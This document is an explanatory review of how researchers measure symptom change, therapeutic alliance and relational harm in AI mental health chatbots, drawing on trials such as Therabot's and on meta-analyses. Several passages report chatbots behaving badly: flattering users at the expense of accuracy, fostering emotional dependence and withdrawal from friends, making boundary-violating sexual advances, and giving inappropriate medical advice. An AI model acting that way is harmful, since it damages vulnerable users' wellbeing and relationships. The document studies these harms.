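# Measuring therapeutic alliance and relational harm in AI mental health chatbots

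## What these studies measure and the kinds of chatbot they test

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation, usually in typed text. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, an early example, picked key words out of a typed sentence and turned them into open-ended questions. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) mention anecdotes of people using ELIZA for mental health support, although Weizenbaum opposed treating mental disorders this way. Demand for mental health support from chatbots has grown a good deal since. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes this partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and an insurance system that leaves many Americans without options.

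Researchers studying whether mental health chatbots help people have mostly borrowed two tools from psychotherapy research. Symptom questionnaires track how depressed or anxious a person is. Alliance questionnaires measure the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between client and therapist (agreement on goals and tasks, and an emotional bond), and psychologists wrote them with human therapists in mind. Neither tool was designed to detect when a user who feels better and likes the chatbot has become unable to stop using it.

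### Three kinds of chatbot

Therapy chatbots, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, are built and offered for mental health support. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are presented as a friend, partner or character. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, help with a wide range of requests, including tax forms, poems and personal problems such as divorce.

These labels describe what the maker offers, and users pay them little attention. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 Belgians who had used AI chatbots for that purpose. In the general-public group, 87% had used ChatGPT and 2.5% had used Replika; among the students, 96% had used ChatGPT and none had used Replika. About one student in eight used a chatbot for company or to feel less lonely, which is the intended use of companion chatbots. The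 study recruited through newspaper articles, LinkedIn, lectures and a course-credit scheme, so its percentages do not represent Belgium as a whole, but recruitment is unlikely to explain so large a lead for ChatGPT.

Chatbots also differ in how they produce their replies. In a scripted chatbot, developers write the replies in advance, and a set of rules or a decision tree selects among them. Wysa and Woebot both started out this way. A generative chatbot, such as Therabot or ChatGPT, composes each reply afresh using a large language model, a statistical system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A clinician can read every possible scripted reply before a patient does, but scripted replies are stiff, which, according to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, often makes it harder to form an alliance. Clinicians can't review a generative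 chatbot's replies in advance, and an update to the underlying model can change the behaviour that an earlier trial tested.

The literature does not draw this distinction consistently. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, found that one review classed Woebot as "retrieval-based" (choosing from a stock of existing replies) and another classed it as AI-driven. Both labels are defensible, since a program can use machine learning to choose a reply without generating any text. An "AI chatbot" in an older review may therefore well be a program that generates no text.

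Diel and colleagues point out that existing reviews concentrate on chatbots deployed as clinical tools, typically with oversight and safeguards, while much of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. A good trial result for Therabot is therefore weak evidence about how ChatGPT affects a teenager who uses it alone.

### How many people use them for support

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives one of the lower figures for adults. In the February 2026 survey it draws on, 10% of Americans ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The share using one for emotional support or advice falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

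Other surveys report much higher use. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Its definition included companionship and social interaction as well as support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts the figure at 27% of American adults online, and its category also covers both emotional and social ties. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, found that 35% reported using AI for mental health support at least once a week.

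That last figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's. Age cannot explain the gap, because only 20% of Pew's under-30s had *ever* used chatbots this way, while 35% of the other sample did so every week. The higher figure comes from a commercial online panel, whose members may use technology much more than most people. Asking about "mental health support" may also have led people to count things that Pew's "emotional support or advice" did not. Pew's figure is probably the safer guide to the adult population, though neither survey shows how much of the difference is due to wording.

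*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Around two in five of these users did so at least monthly. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a figure of nearly 3% among adolescents surveyed in England. A real sixfold difference in how many young people confide in chatbots is hard to believe, and the deliberately everyday wording of the US survey may explain part of the gap.

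Some of the larger percentages also describe only a subset of adults. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who already used generative AI turned to it for mental health support. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The second figure matters more for safety because the people most likely to bring their troubles to a chatbot are also the ones who could be harmed most if it goes badly.

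### Symptoms, the relationship, and harm done through it

A study of any of these chatbots may measure a change in symptoms, the quality of the relationship, or harm the relationship causes. Results on one cannot substitute for results on another. According to Bernaerts and colleagues' summary, the first randomised trial of Therabot found that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders decreased and that participants formed a working alliance with the program. Both results are encouraging, but they don't show whether participants saw more or less of their friends, or how they would have reacted if the program had been switched off.

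Relational harm comes from the user's relationship with the chatbot, or from the chatbot's effect on the user's relationships with other people. The central case is emotional dependence, in which a user finds it hard to rely less on a chatbot for comfort, and this reliance causes distress or displaces other parts of life. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles, and 36 of them dealt with dependence and attachment, more than any other topic.

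Relational harm differs from the harm of a wrong or dangerous answer. If a chatbot advises someone to stop a psychiatric drug overnight, the advice is as dangerous to a new user as to a user of two years, and a pharmacist could spot the error from that message alone. By contrast, a woman might cancel dinner with her friends for the fourth week in a row so that she can stay in and talk to her companion chatbot. Every message it sent her may have been kind and accurate, so someone could read them all without finding anything to correct.

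Diel and colleagues draw much the same line. They put emotional dependence, "pseudosocial" bonding and social withdrawal in one group of harms, and hallucinations (false statements that the model generates) and poor responses to a crisis in another, as safety failures. The AI Security Institute's analysis of a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion service, shows how far apart the two can be. During one service outage, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual hourly rate, and across outages many users described anxiety, restlessness and disturbed sleep. No bad answer caused this, since the chatbot was giving no answers. (The people who post during an outage are presumably the most attached, so the episode says nothing about how common such reactions are.)

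Whether a harm is relational depends on how it comes about, and the number of messages is only a rough guide to that. A boundary violation, such as a sexual advance from a program in a helping role, can happen in a single message, but it still counts as relational harm because the harm comes from the role and the trust that goes with it. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, can be either a safety failure or a relational harm. Diel and colleagues list it as a safety failure, which fits a single endorsement of a bad plan. Months of agreement that leave a user impatient with friends who argue back look more like relational harm.

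### How researchers judge a questionnaire

Most of the evidence on all of this comes from questionnaires, and a questionnaire can fail in several ways.

Reliability is the consistency of its scores. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos, then 64, then 75 for the same person in the same minute is unreliable. Researchers can check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice, but more often they report Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting and reflects how closely the answers to the different items go together. When the items vary to a similar degree,

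α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Alpha normally falls between 0 and 1. Roughly, and on the assumption that the items all tap the same trait equally well, it is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. The rest is noise.

About a tenth of the variation in scores is noise at an alpha of 0.9, compared with well over half at 0.4. For a six-item questionnaire, an alpha of 0.9 requires an average correlation of 0.6 between items, so someone who agrees strongly with one statement will usually agree with the others. An alpha of 0.4 requires an average correlation of only 0.1, so the items are barely related. At that alpha, a score will typically miss a person's true level by nearly 0.8 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), against about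 0.3 at an alpha of 0.9. Noise also weakens the correlations a study observes between measures. If bonding with a chatbot truly correlated at 0.5 with some perfectly measured outcome, a bonding scale with an alpha of 0.4 would show a correlation of only about 0.32.

Researchers conventionally call a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 acceptable and 0.8 good. Bernaerts and colleagues translated a six-item digital alliance questionnaire into Dutch and obtained alphas of 0.73 among students and 0.83 among the general public, which they described as acceptable and good. With six items, those values correspond to average correlations between items of roughly 0.31 and 0.45.

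A high alpha is fairly easy to get, because adding items raises it. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. Asking the same question twice in slightly different words also raises alpha.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what its name claims. It can give consistent results without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can always read five kilos heavy. No single number settles validity, so researchers check whether the items cover the whole concept, whether scores agree with other measures of the same thing, and whether they stay distinct from measures of different things. That last check is important with chatbots because if the people who score high on "alliance" are just the people who like the app, the questionnaire has measured customer satisfaction. Bernaerts and colleagues found preliminary associations between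 alliance scores and how people used the chatbot. These could be a sign that the questionnaire works, since a good working relationship ought to keep people coming back, but habit or dependence would also do so.

Factor structure is the pattern of which items go together. If a questionnaire is supposed to measure three things, the answers should fall into three clusters, and factor analysis tests whether they do. If all the items rise and fall together instead, the subscale scores carry little separate information. Alpha does not show whether the items form the expected clusters. For example, if six items form two clusters of three, with correlations of 0.8 inside each cluster and zero between them, the questionnaire measures two unrelated things but still has an alpha of 0.74, which is usually considered acceptable. A structure found among the clients of human therapists also may not hold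 among chatbot users. If it does hold across both groups, this is called measurement invariance.

### Why users, outside raters and logs disagree

Even a sound questionnaire measures only the user's view of the relationship. Researchers can also have an outsider rate the conversations, or analyse the chat logs. The three methods can produce quite different results for the same relationship.

Users know how the conversations felt and what happened afterwards, but they are less able to judge the quality of the advice. In McBain and colleagues' youth survey, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice. Outside raters are more critical. Diel and colleagues report that chatbot replies fall short of clinical standards in vignette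 studies, where researchers give a chatbot prepared mental health queries. These findings are compatible because a reply can comfort a user and still omit the question about suicide that a clinician would have asked.

Raters also disagree with each other more than their percentage agreement suggests. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether each of 370 ChatGPT conversations concerned mental health. The two raters agreed on 94% of them. Most of the conversations clearly did not concern mental health, though, and two raters who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it was 0.65, which implies that chance alone would have produced about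 83% agreement. Whether a chatbot is fostering dependence is surely harder to judge than whether a conversation concerns mental health.

Chat logs don't rely on people's memory and can include hundreds of thousands of conversations, but researchers still have to decide what to count. The same researchers used a language model to sort 620,699 conversations. When they counted only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, 0.21% qualified. When they counted any mental health content, 4.9% did, 23 times as many. In the validation sample, a third of the conversations that the model flagged were false alarms. These percentages are also shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with Pew's 10%, which is a share of people. Someone who has forty conversations with ChatGPT about recipes and one about a breakup would count as a user in Pew's figure,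 but at most one of their 41 conversations would count in the logs.

A chat log doesn't record the rest of the user's life. It may show two hours of conversation every night, but not whether those hours replaced sleep, television or time with a spouse. Friends and therapists could fill in some of this, but many don't know about the chatbot. In the American youth survey, 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. Among the Belgian students who were or had been in psychological treatment, 35 of 42 had not mentioned the chatbot to their therapist.

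## Symptom questionnaires and trial designs

Most of the evidence that chatbots relieve depression and anxiety comes from two short questionnaires. Sohn, Ha and colleagues collected 39 randomised trials in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*. Researchers measured depression with the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) in 23 of them and anxiety with the seven-item Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) in 21.

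### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

People filling in the PHQ-9 rate how often, over the past two weeks, they have had each of nine problems: little interest or pleasure in doing things, low mood, bad sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, being slowed down or restless, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. Clinicians usually look further when the score is 10 or more, but a diagnosis requires an interview.

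The nine items of the PHQ-9 follow the symptom list for depression in the American psychiatric manual, so they cover mood, physical symptoms and thinking. People usually fill in the form alone, and *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves little chance to clarify an answer. A new father whose baby wakes him every night and a man who lies awake with dread can both score 3 for sleep. Four of the trials in Sohn and colleagues' review used the PHQ-8, which drops the item on death and self-harm, so it can't detect a rise in suicidal thoughts.

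The GAD-7 works the same way. Its seven items cover feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying, worrying about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. Totals run from 0 to 21, and the usual thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety are 5, 10 and 15.

How far must a score fall before anyone should care? Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, take about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7 as the smallest changes that matter clinically. For one person the bar should be higher, because a single score contains noise. If SD is the standard deviation of scores and α is Cronbach's alpha, noise alone will keep 95% of individual changes within

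1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − α)

In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the PHQ-9 had an alpha of 0.87, and the effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 5.7. With these values, the reliable change formula gives a threshold of about 5.7 points. A patient whose score drops by four points may be better, or may have answered a little differently that day. Averaging over a group cancels much of this noise, so a trial can detect a difference of two or three points that would mean little for one patient.

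### From scores to an effect

People tend to join a study when they feel bad, and many of them will feel somewhat better a month later whatever happens. A trial therefore assigns people at random to the chatbot or to a comparison group, and subtracts one group's change from the other's. To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers divide the result by the standard deviation:

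d = (change with the chatbot − change in the comparison group) / SD

Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Papers differ on whether they report a benefit as positive or negative; here a minus sign always means that the chatbot group ended up with fewer symptoms than the comparison group. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5.7, a d of −0.40 means the chatbot group scored about 2.3 points lower.

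The meaning of d depends heavily on what the comparison group received. Suppose PHQ-9 scores fall by four points among people using a chatbot. The same four-point drop would favor the chatbot if people on a waiting list improved by one point, show no difference if people talking to ChatGPT also improved by four, and favor the therapist if a therapist's clients improved by seven.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list tests whether having the chatbot is better than having nothing yet. As Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, the difference between the groups includes the effects of the chatbot's therapeutic content, but also of the attention, hope and novelty that come with getting something new. Participants know which group they are in and rate their own symptoms, so their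 expectations can directly bias their answers. An active comparison, such as a self-help book, removes some of these effects. Using ChatGPT as the comparison removes more, since both groups get a fluent program that answers at any hour, and the remaining difference is what the therapeutic design adds.

### The Therabot trial

The first trial of a generative therapy chatbot used a waiting list as its control. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on the waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they kept access without prompts for another four.

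Symptoms fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, for all three conditions and at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, gives average falls at eight weeks of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These widely quoted percentages describe the Therabot users alone, without subtracting any improvement in the waiting-list group. If depression symptoms in that group had fallen by 20% over the same period, for instance, the fall attributable to Therabot would be 31 percentage points. The announcement also likens the results to those of the best cognitive therapy with a human provider. The trial had no therapist group, so that comparison relies on figures from other studies with other patients.

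About 95% of the Therabot group interacted with the program. Average use over the four weeks was 260 messages, 24 days and 6.18 hours, or about 13 minutes a day. The group's mean score on the Working Alliance Inventory was 3.59 (standard deviation 1.27), which Heinz and colleagues describe as comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. The sections on alliance discuss whether the two scores can be compared.

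Staff monitored the conversations throughout the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. There were 28 interventions for 106 people, roughly one for every four participants. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a clinical team that read the conversations, which someone who downloads a chatbot at home doesn't have. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

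Participants still had access to Therabot when they filled in the last questionnaire at eight weeks, so the trial can't show whether their improvement would have lasted without it. That matters for assessing dependence on the program.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one, which the Therabot trial did not do. They randomised 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment into three groups. The first group, of 44, used ChatMind, a generative app built around solution-focused therapy, in which the conversation moves from a problem to a small step the person could take. The second, of 60, talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist. Both groups were to have nine sessions in three weeks. The remaining 43 people only filled in the questionnaires.

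Compared with no treatment, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = −0.47, 95% interval −0.84 to −0.11) and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = −0.44, −0.82 to −0.06). About a quarter of each difference came from the untreated group, whose scores rose by 0.64 points. Neither difference reached the 3.3 points that the paper treats as clinically important, but these are averages, so a few people could still have improved by as much as ten points.

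The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points, with an interval from 2.59 in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. The whole interval lies within the paper's 3.3-point threshold for a clinically important difference, so a gap of that size looks unlikely. A non-significant result alone would not show this, because the trial could simply have been too small to detect a difference. ChatMind's therapeutic design seems to have added little to three weeks of talking to ChatGPT.

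The trial's results are fragile, though. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind's advantage over no treatment was barely statistically significant (P = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), and that was on a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would have given about 0.09. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis without this correction. Participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

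Neither chatbot significantly changed anxiety, well-being or scores on the Overall Depression Severity and Impairment Scale (ODSIS), which measures how much depression interferes with daily life. Kuta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may affect symptoms more than functioning. The data are consistent with this but hardly establish it, because the interval for ChatMind on the ODSIS runs from −0.66 to 0.15, which easily includes an effect as large as the one on the PHQ-9.

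### Why the pooled results differ

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, so it should help settle questions that a trial of 147 people is too small to answer. In most of the 2026 meta-analyses, chatbots reduced depression slightly, but the results for anxiety conflict.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. All the chatbots delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. The effect on depression was −0.40, and the effect on anxiety was practically zero. A month earlier, Shao and colleagues found benefits of about the same size for depression and anxiety in university students. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented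 Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included only adults who had at least mild symptoms at the start, and found the largest effect on depression.

| Review | Trials pooled (depression / anxiety) | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 / 8 | −0.40 | −0.03, not significant |
| Shao and colleagues, against a waiting list or low-intensity comparison | 3 / 4 | −0.41 | −0.44 |
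| Shao and colleagues, against another chatbot | 2 / 2 | +0.17, not significant | +0.19, not significant |
| Gong and colleagues | 27 / 25 | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| Sohn and colleagues | 38 / 34 | −0.31 | −0.28 |

The first two rows have no trials in common, so their different results for anxiety need not contradict each other. Shao and colleagues' estimates draw on trials of students. By far the largest is the Israeli trial of Kai, a generative chatbot (a later section covers its alliance results). They left the 2017 trial of Woebot out of their averages because its published figures did not fit their method. Yuan and colleagues included it, along with trials of new mothers, Malawian health workers and people with irritable bowel syndrome. Eight of their ten trials tested chatbots that choose from existing replies, so their average is weak evidence about generative programs like Therabot.

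Yuan and colleagues offer two reasons for the missing effect on anxiety. The first is that fewer trials measured it, so statistical power may have been too low, but this is hard to accept because the interval (−0.145 to 0.087) excludes all but a trivial average benefit. The second is more plausible. Effective treatment for anxiety often has people face what they fear in gradual steps, and only one of the trials included this.

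The measured effect also depends on who takes part. In Sohn and colleagues' review, the effect on depression was −0.64 in clinical samples, −0.34 in people with milder symptoms and −0.07 in people without notable symptoms. Someone who starts at 3 on the PHQ-9 has almost no room to improve. Sohn and colleagues also suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards average. That would explain why very depressed people improve more, but not why the difference between the chatbot and comparison groups is larger, since the comparison group's scores drift back as well.

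Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. Gong and colleagues worked from each group's change since the start, and apparently divided by the standard deviation of those changes instead of the standard deviation of the scores. When scores before and after correlate at r, the two are related by

SD of changes = SD of scores × √(2(1 − r))

For trials that did not report the necessary depression figures, they assumed a correlation of 0.85, which makes the divisor 0.55 times its usual size and the effect nearly twice as large. If that held for all their trials, their effect of −0.55 would shrink to about −0.30 on the ordinary scale, almost exactly Sohn and colleagues' result.

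The estimated benefit also depends on how the trials are weighted. When Yuan and colleagues split their trials by type of chatbot, the average effect was −0.25 for chatbots that choose existing replies and −0.27 for generative ones. Both effects are smaller than the overall −0.40, which would be impossible if all three averages used the same weights. The split averages evidently give large trials more weight, and with that weighting the average for all ten trials is about −0.25, or 1.4 points on the PHQ-9. Small trials therefore reported larger benefits. This pattern would be expected if small trials with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, and a statistical test for it was positive in both this review and Sohn and colleagues'.

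Comparison conditions should explain much of the remaining variation, but the pattern across trials is odd. Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect against books (−0.53) than against waiting lists (−0.19), which would imply that reading a self-help book is worse than doing nothing. The trials probably differed in other ways. In four of the five book trials the average age was under 27, while about 60% of the people in the three waiting-list trials came from the Malawian one, which found almost no effect. Only a trial that randomises people between comparison conditions, as Kuta and colleagues' did, can isolate the difference. The two trials in Shao and colleagues' third row did something similar, comparing a problem-solving program called MYLO with ELIZA, the program from the 1960s. MYLO showed no reliable advantage, though the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate one.

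This evidence suggests a small average benefit for depression over a few weeks, compared with little or no help, but it doesn't predict how any particular chatbot will perform. Yuan and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new, similar trial could lie anywhere from −1.09 to 0.30. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, often because participants rated their own symptoms. Benefits also seem to fade. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect on depression fell from −0.55 to −0.32 at follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant.

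### Two users with the same score

Two people in a trial could give identical answers to every PHQ-9 item even if one had grown closer to friends and the other had withdrawn from them. Suppose that Nadia and Tom both start with a score of 14 and finish with 8, moving from moderate to mild depression. A six-point fall is just large enough that noise is unlikely to explain it. Nadia used the chatbot to plan a first coffee with an old friend and now sees friends twice a week. Tom has stopped returning his friends' calls and confides only in the chatbot.

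| PHQ-9 item | Start → end, both users | Nadia's reason | Tom's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 2 → 1 | Looks forward to seeing friends | Looks forward to the nightly chat |
| Low mood | 2 → 1 | Has company again | The chatbot comforts him |
| Sleep problems | 2 → 1 | Worries less in bed | Talks his worries out before bed |
| Tiredness | 2 → 2 | Busy weeks | Late nights |
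| Appetite | 1 → 1 | No change | No change |
| Feeling like a failure | 2 → 1 | Friends were glad to hear from her | The chatbot reassures him |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 → 1 | Broods less | Broods less |
| Slowed down or restless | 1 → 0 | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 → 0 | None | None |

The first item comes closest to separating them, but it covers pleasure in "doing things" without specifying which things, so talking to a chatbot counts as much as dinner with a friend. The form also includes an unscored question about how difficult these problems have made work, home life and getting along with other people. Tom could truthfully answer "not difficult at all" because he has few people left in his life.

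Tom's anxiety score on the GAD-7 might even improve because he has withdrawn. If other people make him nervous, avoiding them will leave him calmer for a while.

A trial report would count the two as identical successes. The PHQ-9 can still be a good questionnaire. Tom really is less depressed, and that is worth something, but his score isn't evidence about the rest of his life.

### Measures that would tell them apart

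A loneliness scale is the obvious addition, and the shortest common version has only three questions. It may not be enough, because Tom might not feel lonely while he has the chatbot. Researchers would also need to ask about his contact with other people, such as how many hours he spent with them last week and whom he would tell if something went wrong. A measure of daily functioning such as the ODSIS would show whether he is working, leaving the house and keeping up with people. Repeating all the questions a month after access ends would show how much of the improvement depends on still having the chatbot.

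Trials seldom measure loneliness or time spent with other people. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the outcome measures of 15 trials of CBT chatbots. In this list, only one trial has a loneliness scale, and none measures time spent with other people. One includes a general health questionnaire that touches on everyday activities. Depression and anxiety scales dominate the list, though it may omit some secondary measures.

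Results are hard to interpret in studies that also measure loneliness. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a two-week pilot with 116 people in the analysis, distress fell slightly (g = −0.21) and well-being rose slightly, while loneliness did not change significantly (g = −0.11, interval −0.26 to 0.04). The intervals for distress and loneliness overlap too much to tell whether loneliness fell less than distress.

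Research on older people has paid more attention to loneliness. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* found ten studies that measured loneliness before and after people used a conversational program, and average loneliness did not get worse in any of them. None of the studies in that review used an objective scale of social isolation, so a participant who felt less lonely while seeing fewer people would have counted as an improvement there too.

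## The Working Alliance Inventory and the scores chatbots receive

Therabot's alliance score of 3.59 came from the Working Alliance Inventory. Studies of Woebot, Wysa and several newer chatbots have used the same questionnaire, and they often compare their results with those from human therapy as well. The questionnaire's three parts come from a theory that the American psychologist Edward Bordin published in 1979.

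### Goals, tasks and bond

Psychoanalysts had long written about an alliance between analyst and patient. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) restated the idea to cover any kind of therapy, and suggested that it might apply to teaching and parenting too. In Bordin's account, client and therapist agree on goals, meaning what they want to change, and on tasks, meaning what each will do to bring the change about. They also form a bond, which always includes some trust and may include much more.

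These parts differ from one therapy to another. A psychoanalyst's patient says whatever comes to mind, to try to understand how their own ways of thinking and feeling add to their unhappiness. A behaviour therapist's client may only want to be more assertive, and may keep a daily record of when they spoke up and when they gave in. Bordin was convinced that such tasks work better when the therapist can connect them vividly with the problem that brought the client in.

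Bonds also differ in kind. In Bordin's view, the bond with a therapist who hands over a form for recording assertive acts is unlike the bond with one who talks about their own feelings, and neither has to be the stronger. Comparing alliances by their scores misses this difference, because a score can only show that a bond is stronger or weaker.

Bordin proposed that the success of a therapy depends partly, and perhaps entirely, on the strength of the alliance, though he admitted that there was still little direct evidence for this. He also noticed that people can form an alliance without trying to change anything. He wrote in a footnote that prison staff and inmates typically agree to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. A lonely user could form a similar alliance with an agreeable chatbot.

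### From 36 items to 12

Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg turned the theory into a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, in 1989. It has 36 statements, 12 for each part of the alliance. Clients rate each statement from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"), so totals run from 36 to 252, according to the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a Chicago rehabilitation hospital that catalogues such measures. Horvath and Marx describe a strong alliance as one in which client and counsellor both value the goals, see their work in sessions as relevant and effective, and trust and accept each other.

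In 2006 Hatcher and Gillaspy cut the questionnaire to 12 items, four for each part, and recommended five answer options instead of seven. Chatbot researchers generally use this version, the WAI-SR. In *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, Jasper, Weise and colleagues (2014) gave the German version to people in treatment for tinnitus (a persistent ringing in the ears). Its answer options are "seldom", "sometimes", "fairly often", "very often" and "always". There is no "never", so a client who has never felt liked by the therapist has to choose "seldom".

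Some researchers still use seven options, and *The working alliance in stuttering treatment* reports 12-item scores out of a maximum of 84. An answer of "sometimes" earns 4 points out of 7 on the original scale but 2 out of 5 on the newer one. According to *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome*, a study of hospital patients with anorexia, the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly. Other alliance questionnaires cause the same difficulty. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed Belgian chatbot users, who averaged 29.11 on a six-item digital version, but that score is a sum of six answers, so it can't be compared with a WAI-SR mean.

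Suppose that Tom, the user who confides only in his chatbot, fills in the WAI-SR about it.

| Subscale | Two of its four items, paraphrased | Tom's four answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | We are working towards goals we both agreed on; we both understand what changes would be good for me | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3.00 |
| Task | These sessions make it clearer how I could change; we are tackling my problem in the right way | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.75 |
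| Bond | It likes me; it cares about me even when I do things it disapproves of | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.75 |

Tom's answers add up to 42, so his mean is 3.50. Jasper and colleagues called any mean of 3.45 or more "high", so his alliance would count as strong even though he doesn't find the sessions very helpful. They chose the cutoff themselves because they had no suitable norms.

A counsellor who saw these answers would probably ask Tom what he wanted to change. *CCMH's Working Alliance Inventory*, a guide for American college counselling centres, recommends the form so that clinicians can notice a problem in the relationship early and deal with it.

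### Putting the chatbot's name on the form

The form is easy to adapt for chatbots. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, replaced "therapist" with "Woebot", so users rated how often they believed Woebot liked them. The chatbot asked the questions itself, thanked users for their answers and went on to its usual mood check. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, did the same with Wysa.

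These two studies are now old, but newer ones have kept their method. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) put Clare's name on the form. Clare is a chatbot that talks to people by phone and text and combines a language model with fixed rules. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (2026), by the same three researchers, followed Clare's users for eight weeks. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) studied Pat, a generative program that coaches parents of children with behaviour problems. The parents, in Argentina and Paraguay, also attended video groups with a human therapist.

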